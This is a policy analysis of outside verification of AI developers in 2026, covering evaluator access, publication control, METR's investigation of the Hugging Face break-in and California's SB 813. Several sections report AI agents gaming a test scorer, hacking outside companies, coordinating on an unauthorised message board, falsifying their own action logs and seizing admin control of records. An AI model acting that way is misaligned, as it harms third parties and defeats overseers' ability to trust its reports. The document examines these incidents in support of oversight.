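When assessors speak to staff, companies have reason to worry that an engineer might mention an unreleased product or that an employee with a grievance might give a one-sided account. OpenAI's terms for an Apollo assessment in November 2026 show one way to manage the risk. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff the assessors may speak to. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing information from those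 conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Asking for corroboration is fair, since one person's memory can be wrong. The rule works worst for things that leave no written record, such as a manager pressuring a tester to sign off. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would not learn what it was. Letting the company choose the interviewees is harder to defend, because the company can prevent the verifier from interviewing the person who objected.

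Employees who talk to a verifier also need protection. SB 53's ban on retaliation does not cover disclosures to private verifiers, so employees might have to rely on a contract or another law. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblowing channels and, at the highest assurance levels, rewards for employees who reveal things the company has hidden from its auditors.

### Incident logs

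An incident log can show that something the company thought unlikely has already happened. For the biological weapons claim, the verifier would look for users who got past the safeguards, monitoring alerts that staff dismissed, and cases where the model gave more help than expected from the tests. The log should cover more than the incidents a developer must report to the state, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses.

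Events in 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn without these records. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet. Two of the companies learned of the break-in from Anthropic, so a verifier could not have found out by asking them beforehand. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar breaches, including the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 editorial in Science, Holz credits the companies for reporting the breaches but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or verified them.

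An incident log contains only what the company noticed and recorded. The raw records of Anthropic's test runs, for example, existed before anyone at the company knew about the break-ins. A verifier would therefore need the raw records, or at least a random sample of them, as well as the log.

Opening these records to a verifier exposes the developer, because they may contain customers' private conversations, weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed, and evidence that a regulator or an injured party could use. Customers' privacy is the easiest to protect, because the developer can remove names or let the verifier search the records without taking them away. Nothing can remove the legal risk entirely, because sometimes the verifier will find that the developer did something wrong.

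### Keeping secrets on both sides

Other industries have ways to show valuable secrets to outsiders. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean rooms", closed environments where selected people can study confidential files, and "clean teams", who see the files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. Auditors would work at the developer's offices or on monitored company laptops, and would be bound by confidentiality agreements and liable for breaking them.

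Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A developer that sees the questions can train the model on them, and a good score then means little. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without consent. They also suggest planting distinctive text in the test set, so that an evaluator could later detect whether a model had been trained on it.

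Technology might eventually enforce some of these promises. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations inside secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other. So far they have tried this only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

Some of the measures under discussion would protect the developer but hinder the verifier. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An observer would discourage staff from speaking frankly. If the ban covered whole organisations, each verifier would depend on a single developer. Brundage and colleagues note that it is a concern under independence rules in other industries when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an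 auditor's fees.

### Who controls publication

The confidentiality rules matter most when a verifier wants to publish bad news. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators, but said those it had worked with before controlled what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to be able to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

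Researchers had tried to settle such questions in an open letter on 18 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) concerns embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer on a continuing basis. The letter had more than 100 signatories when it appeared, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* later put the number above 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI researcher, as well as Brundage and Fathom's Andrew Freedman. They ask for at least the following:

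- Evaluators control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and take no payment that depends on their findings. No AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company may redact reports only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security.
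- Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

Many of the signatories lead evaluation organisations and would gain from these terms, but their fear of retaliation is plausible. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The letter does not address the hardest part of its remedy, which is who would fund an evaluator after a developer ended its access.

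Its permitted reasons for redaction are also open to dispute. They include "critical interests in intellectual property", and a person with experience of the labs told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's training method might be both its main commercial advantage and the reason its model hides its intentions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR in October shows how to narrow the problem. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers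 employee-level access*. But SecureBio and other evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier need its permission to publish.

The right to object publicly makes a misleading redaction embarrassing, but readers still cannot judge the missing passage. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and would leave disputes over redaction to arbitration. For the biological weapons claim, a regulator could then read details too dangerous to publish.

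### Legal protection for testers

A verifier invited by a company will usually have permission to attack its models. Uninvited researchers may lack that permission, so Bommasani and colleagues favour a safe harbour to protect them from lawsuits and account bans. In 2024, *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), listed these researchers' exposure to copyright and contract claims among the main risks of outside access.

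Invited verifiers worry instead that a company might sue them over an honest report that drove away its customers or lowered its share price. Most auditors are far smaller than the companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues expect some to decline to audit the riskiest systems for this reason. They support a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse what they see. They do not want blanket immunity, which could leave an injured person unable to recover damages from either the developer or a careless auditor.

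### What full access cannot settle

Suppose the verifier of the biological weapons claim gets everything it asked for and finds that the pass mark was set before the tests, the model failed to help even without safeguards, the testers had enough time, and the logs contain nothing alarming. It could then report that it searched thoroughly and found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold. This would not show that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, because a more skilled tester, or a user with a better method, might draw out an ability that earlier testers missed.

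Models that recognise tests widen this gap, and deeper access only partly closes it. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic suppressed internal patterns linked to test awareness in two of its models and then saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. This suggests that ordinary tests had made those models look somewhat better than they were. But a verifier using the same technique could not be sure it had suppressed all of a model's test awareness. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe no one is watching or controlling them.

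The company, too, might deceive the verifier. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. A verifier can examine everything it receives and still not know what the company left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature with a small change. At AAL-3 and above, auditors would track the company's use of computing power to look for hidden models, but the methods for doing this reliably are immature.

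Measurement gets harder as models act more independently. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many existing evaluation practices suit agents poorly, because agents pursue open-ended goals over long periods and interact with their surroundings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a group of agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

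Testing can still be useful. Mallen, the Redwood researcher, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue long-term goals beyond the task. This evidence covers only the models that evaluators have studied, and developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit conclusion to state the model version, safeguards and uses it covers, and to lapse when any of them changes materially. A certificate for the biological weapons claim might need review within weeks if the developer retrained the model or gave it a new tool.

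## Access by invitation: the Hugging Face investigation and the company pledges of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both companies acted voluntarily, so they had a large say in what the outsiders could examine and publish. Their terms are some of the best evidence of what access verifiers get when no law requires developers to grant it.

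### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people carried out the investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started at its offices that evening. The work was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, making six days in all. The report came out on 26 August.

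The investigators had two main sets of records. One was a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The investigators also asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who were looking into the incident, and talked with nine in some depth.

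METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed most of the activity to an internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

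The return visits improved the report a good deal. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection would tend to miss agents that used the board but took no part in the attack. METR noted the gap in its second private report, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them overlapping with the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. On the third visit, METR also learned that a label running through the agents' messages was an agent's name, and not a stage of one of their projects as it had thought. If OpenAI had held METR to the original two days, METR would have had to publish from the narrower selection or not at all.

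Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so nobody could have read all of this in six days. METR therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR free credits for this, and METR estimates it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised METR's limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the filters that block requests about hacking. METR called switching off the filters crucial. METR took no payment for the investigation. Its standard policy forbids payment for such work but allows free credits.

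The credits did not pay anyone's salary, so they are a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would be, but they show how dependent an investigator can become on its host. In six days, METR used computing credits worth an amount within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated an entire audit would cost at their lowest assurance level. An evaluator that had to buy the computing itself might not have been able to afford the job.

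A bigger worry is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, to interpret the evidence. METR warns that its analysis agents made errors it did not catch for some time, and it expects that others remain. It also warns that the agents' biases probably influenced its own impressions. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential records to a competitor's systems.

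### Checking the records

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied the data they asked for, so they needed a way to tell whether it was complete. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no evidence to the contrary. METR also checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing.

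This is a sensible technique, and other verifiers could copy it. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, so the technique would not reveal anything missing from both.

Another reason to doubt the records was that in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the log of its own actions. The cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot. But by the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that stored it. METR thinks they are unlikely to have altered the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

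Like a financial auditor, an AI verifier has to consider whether the client has altered the records, but the AI itself may also have altered them. A METR post of 6 October argues that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### What the agreement left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

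1. Which models were involved, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble those in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published the day before the agreement. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The question was reasonable, because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that an unintended flaw in the test had made impossible. It also suited OpenAI, since a "yes" would move some of the responsibility from its models to the people who built the test.

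METR had also proposed to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training, but the agreement left out all three topics. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

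OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. On 5 August, a week after the agreement, it disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. METR could not examine either of these, and it could not question the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been the safe thing to do, but it meant that METR could not rerun the model under different conditions to see what had triggered the behaviour.

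OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it was 37 pages, compared with 91 for METR's and Redwood's, and covered events from before the attack to the days after it. Fortune also reported the finding that OpenAI had not known its agents were hacking Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its report that it had investigated why its safeguards failed and had brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

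The two reports differ mainly in what they cover. Both trace most of the attack to an internal research model, and both describe agents communicating through channels they were not supposed to use. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate inquiries, because OpenAI drew on METR's work for its own report. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it. METR's report also provides no check on OpenAI's explanation of why nobody there noticed the attack, which is presumably what regulators would most like to know.

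A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes. If companies would not volunteer this, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity. METR was much more positive, calling OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the exercise an excellent precedent.

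Both descriptions are accurate. OpenAI shared data generously on the agreed questions but excluded the most embarrassing ones from the investigation. More transcripts could not have made up for that, just as a complete cockpit recording would not enable a crash investigator to judge an airline's maintenance if the airline had ruled maintenance out of scope.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

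METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Such a statement gives the evaluator some leverage. If OpenAI had insisted on removing something important, METR could have changed the statement, and readers would have known that something was wrong even if they didn't know what it was.

OpenAI also commented on the draft beyond its redactions, and METR made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on strong working relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its handling of this case might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next one. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

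This is unusually direct evidence of soft pressure, because it comes from the evaluator itself. Money is unlikely to explain the pressure, since METR had refused payment and announced on 14 August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. METR wanted companies to keep inviting investigators in, which is a respectable aim, but it gave METR a reason to go easy on the company it was investigating. Tone and emphasis matter in a 91-page report because most people will read only the opening or a news story about it.

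A legal duty to admit investigators would remove their fear that a harsh report might discourage companies from giving them access, but they would still want to get along with the people whose help they need.

On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident, wider patterns in the risks from AI agents, and how to better anticipate future incidents.

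### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's clause on evaluators as a pledge "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

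If that paraphrase is close to the text, the clause requires little, because the word "or" would let a company comply by having an evaluator test a single model, without an auditor ever checking how the company itself behaves. The pledge is also voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

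Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy, because the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In their open letter of September, evaluators asked that no AI company have other significant business with its evaluators, which would rule Accenture out. Anthropic's own criteria are somewhat looser. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these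 criteria, because it is large enough to survive the loss of one client easily. But an evaluator can have a conflict of interest without being dependent. Accenture sells services alongside Anthropic, so it would be reluctant to publish a report that scared off their shared customers.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement with METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The table compares it with the arrangement at OpenAI.

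| | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Seven questions about one incident | Assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |
| People | Three, for six days on site | Six, with company hardware and office space |
| Access | Datasets that OpenAI supplied; conversations with nine researchers | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use them |
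| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions |

Some of the difference comes from circumstances. OpenAI arranged access in a hurry during a live security incident, whereas Anthropic had weeks to negotiate. Still, Anthropic's terms fix the main defect of the earlier ones, because METR can follow up whatever worries it without first agreeing a list of questions.

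The published accounts leave it unclear whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, these "will remain off limits". UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, instead lists almost the same material as what Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. In that case, METR might be able to see the material and take it into account, but not publish it. If METR cannot see the architecture, it may have trouble judging some risks, such as whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

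Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, UA.News reports. It compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. That comparison overstates METR's independence. Bank inspectors work for the government and banks cannot remove them, whereas METR works in Anthropic's offices at the company's invitation.

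Other evaluators get less access. CNA describes three levels, with METR on the highest and SecureBio on the lowest. SecureBio needs permission to publish. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information than SecureBio and have publication rights similar to METR's. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

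Starting an untested partner with limited access is sensible. But SecureBio now has to finish reviewing Anthropic while hoping that Anthropic will give it more access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. That incentive would be weaker if more access depended on the quality of an evaluator's work, as judged by someone outside the company.

Anthropic's terms for METR seem to have improved late in the talks. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that the company had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters had reported the dispute over control of publication earlier that week. Publicity may have helped, though the talks were private and Anthropic may have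 been moving that way anyway. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the "scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Companies have some reason to be careful about which evaluators they let in. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to a frontier developer is a more attractive target than one that tests only public models. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's own hardware should reduce that risk.

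### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, KJZZ reports. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job "because of the way I communicated with METR". He said that nobody told him what he had said or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked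 intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement of 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their open letter after the dismissal, and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. It generally keeps employment matters private and declined to give further detail. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety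 organisation.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. All three had publicly voiced alarm about AI or OpenAI, which fits the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics. But OpenAI had tolerated the criticism until then, and a company that handles dangerous and valuable information has to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles it. OpenAI's silence about the details could reflect a weak case or ordinary caution about personnel matters.

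The two sides seem to agree that the employees' dealings with outside organisations played some part in their dismissal, and this is enough to cause trouble for verification. Employees who talk to an evaluator need to know what they are allowed to say. If the rules are vague, or the company can apply them afterwards without showing its evidence, the safest course is to say as little as possible. The three employees wrote in their letter that their dismissal was already having this effect on former colleagues. SB 53's ban on retaliation would not help employees in this position.

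A written agreement could prevent much of this. It could list the material that staff may share with the evaluator, name someone who can rule on doubtful cases the same day, and require the company to give reasons to a neutral person outside the company before it disciplines anyone over a conversation with the evaluator. The company could still punish a real leak, but it would first have to show that person that one had happened.

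### Contracts and reports since October

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The terms of Apollo's assessment, which became public in November, limit interviews and publication and are much tighter than those Anthropic gave METR.

On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found a number of new weaknesses. The exercise is some of the best evidence for voluntary access, because two outsiders found faults in a safeguard in use at a company that had recently lost control of its agents. It also covered some of what the July agreement had excluded, although a test of the monitoring system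 cannot establish what went wrong in July. The publication date is little evidence for or against Korbak's fear, since much of the work may have come before the dismissals.

METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, which it published in March, and found several new weaknesses there too. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. It describes both as external reviews, which it has done for Anthropic since 2025, so they may have relied little on the new employee-level access.

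All the company-specific work in METR's list of 2026 updates concerns Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the same accord, and other evaluators may be working inside those companies. But when evaluators need an invitation, they learn most about the companies most willing to invite them.

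## California's 2026 law: state designation, no duty to be verified

The evaluators who worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 had no official standing. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets evaluators apply to California for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but does not require developers to be verified. According to the official history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day by 37 to 0.

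The act consists mostly of instructions to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's Department of Technology. The agency has to write the rules for IVOs, and much of the law's effect depends on decisions it had not yet made when Newsom signed the act.

### Who can become an IVO

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an "AI auditor" as a person, company, university or nonprofit that carries out audits for someone else. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for an AI system to comply with state law. An IVO is an AI auditor that the agency has designated because the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment.

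This definition mixes audits of companies with evaluations of models. Anthropic, which supported the bill, separated the two in its letter to legislators, writing that audits look at internal controls, whereas IVOs can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves". Under the act, only an AI auditor can be an IVO, but a later clause allows an IVO to register without auditing compliance with state law. That clause seems meant for specialists such as SecureBio, but they might not fit the definition, so the agency will have to resolve the ambiguity.

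Unlike SB 53, the act has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It covers all kinds of AI, so an IVO could specialise in verifying hiring software and never assess a frontier model.

An applicant must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and any documents the agency needs to check all this. The agency writes the criteria and must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses.

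The agency must consider these things "with respect to an AI system or model in operation". The wording could matter for frontier AI, because some of the most important tests take place before release. A new model that the developer's staff already use is arguably in operation, but one that has just finished training may not be. Since the list is only a minimum, the agency could add a criterion on pre-release testing.

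The act also does not require the agency to designate anyone. An earlier draft provided that a state commission "shall designate one or more IVOs", but under the enacted version the agency could publish its criteria, find no applicant good enough, and still comply. This could be useful, because an agency that had to designate somebody might lower its standards.

### Pay and independence

An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make payment or its amount depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement, does not depend on the company for operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control.

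The legislature loosened these rules in the last week of debate. The version of 24 August defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Two days later, an amendment dropped "financial" and added the sentence about market rates. A strict reading of the older wording might have excluded any verifier that depended on developers' fees. The act provides no other funding, so this might have left only philanthropically funded organisations, like METR.

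The ban on results-based fees rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer can still hire a more lenient IVO the following year, which was Scholl's main objection to Fathom's model. The phrase "reasonable market rates" will also give little guidance until there is a market. The act does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from one client, or require a waiting period before its staff go to work for a company they have assessed. The agency could add both rules when it writes its criteria.

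### Keeping and losing the designation

The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the IVO's application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
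- lapses in cybersecurity

All of these concern the IVO's own conduct. Earlier drafts also let the state revoke a designation if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete or if a model it had approved caused serious harm, and designations expired after three years. The enacted version sets no expiry date. An IVO still using its 2028 tests in 2031 would keep its status unless the agency decided that those tests fell short of "appropriate standards". The agency must regularly review its own criteria, which gives it a chance to notice outdated tests.

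The only regular information the agency will receive from an IVO under the act is an annual report, which also goes to the Legislature. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods, describe any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence, and update its application. The IVO does not have to name its clients, state how many models it assessed, or disclose what it found, so the reports may not show whether any model failed. An earlier draft would have required the report to include the combined results of the IVO's assessments, the fixes it had told developers to make, and whether they had made them.

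An IVO may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act does not expressly give anyone a right to demand that version. The lack of such a right matters less than it might, because the reports need not contain any findings.

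### No duty to hire, and little protection in court

Under Section 8898.4, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney calls the framework voluntary but also credits the law with "establishing independent, third-party evaluations". The quoted phrase overstates what the law does, because the law establishes a status for evaluators, and an evaluation takes place only if a developer asks for one.

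The agency must also state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system. Fathom had hoped that developers would compete for a seal of approval, but the enacted law provides no certificate for them to display. SB 53's disclosure rule on outside evaluators may put a little pressure on developers instead, because once California has designated some IVOs, customers and journalists can ask why a developer did not use one.

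The act has a modest effect on lawsuits. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and she sues the company. Under a 2025 draft, the court would have started by presuming that the company took reasonable care if the chatbot had been certified. Under the enacted version, the company can point to its audit, the user can reply that the audit didn't cover medical advice, and the court decides how much weight to give each point. A court would probably have admitted such evidence anyway, so the act gives developers little extra reason to seek an audit.

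The clause also gives them no reason to choose an IVO, because it applies to any audit that follows an identified standard, whoever carried it out. It is unclear what counts as an identified standard, because the act does not define the term. The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards, but the act requires it to publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs, not the standards.

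The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained about this vagueness and feared that courts would come to expect voluntary audits of every company. The fear has some basis, because the act rules out liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard. A claimant could still cite the failure alongside other evidence. If judges and juries took such arguments seriously, the threat of lawsuits might lead developers to commission more audits than the act itself would.

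### No right of access

The act gives an IVO no right of access to a developer's safety plans, models, staff or incident records. An IVO gets whatever access the developer agrees to, as METR did at OpenAI.

If a developer refused to show an IVO its log of safeguard failures, the IVO could withdraw or record in its findings that it had not seen the log. The developer would face no penalty under the act, and the IVO would not have to tell the agency. The developer could then hire another IVO that did not ask for the log. The act does not protect employees who speak to an IVO, or an IVO that a developer sues over an honest report.

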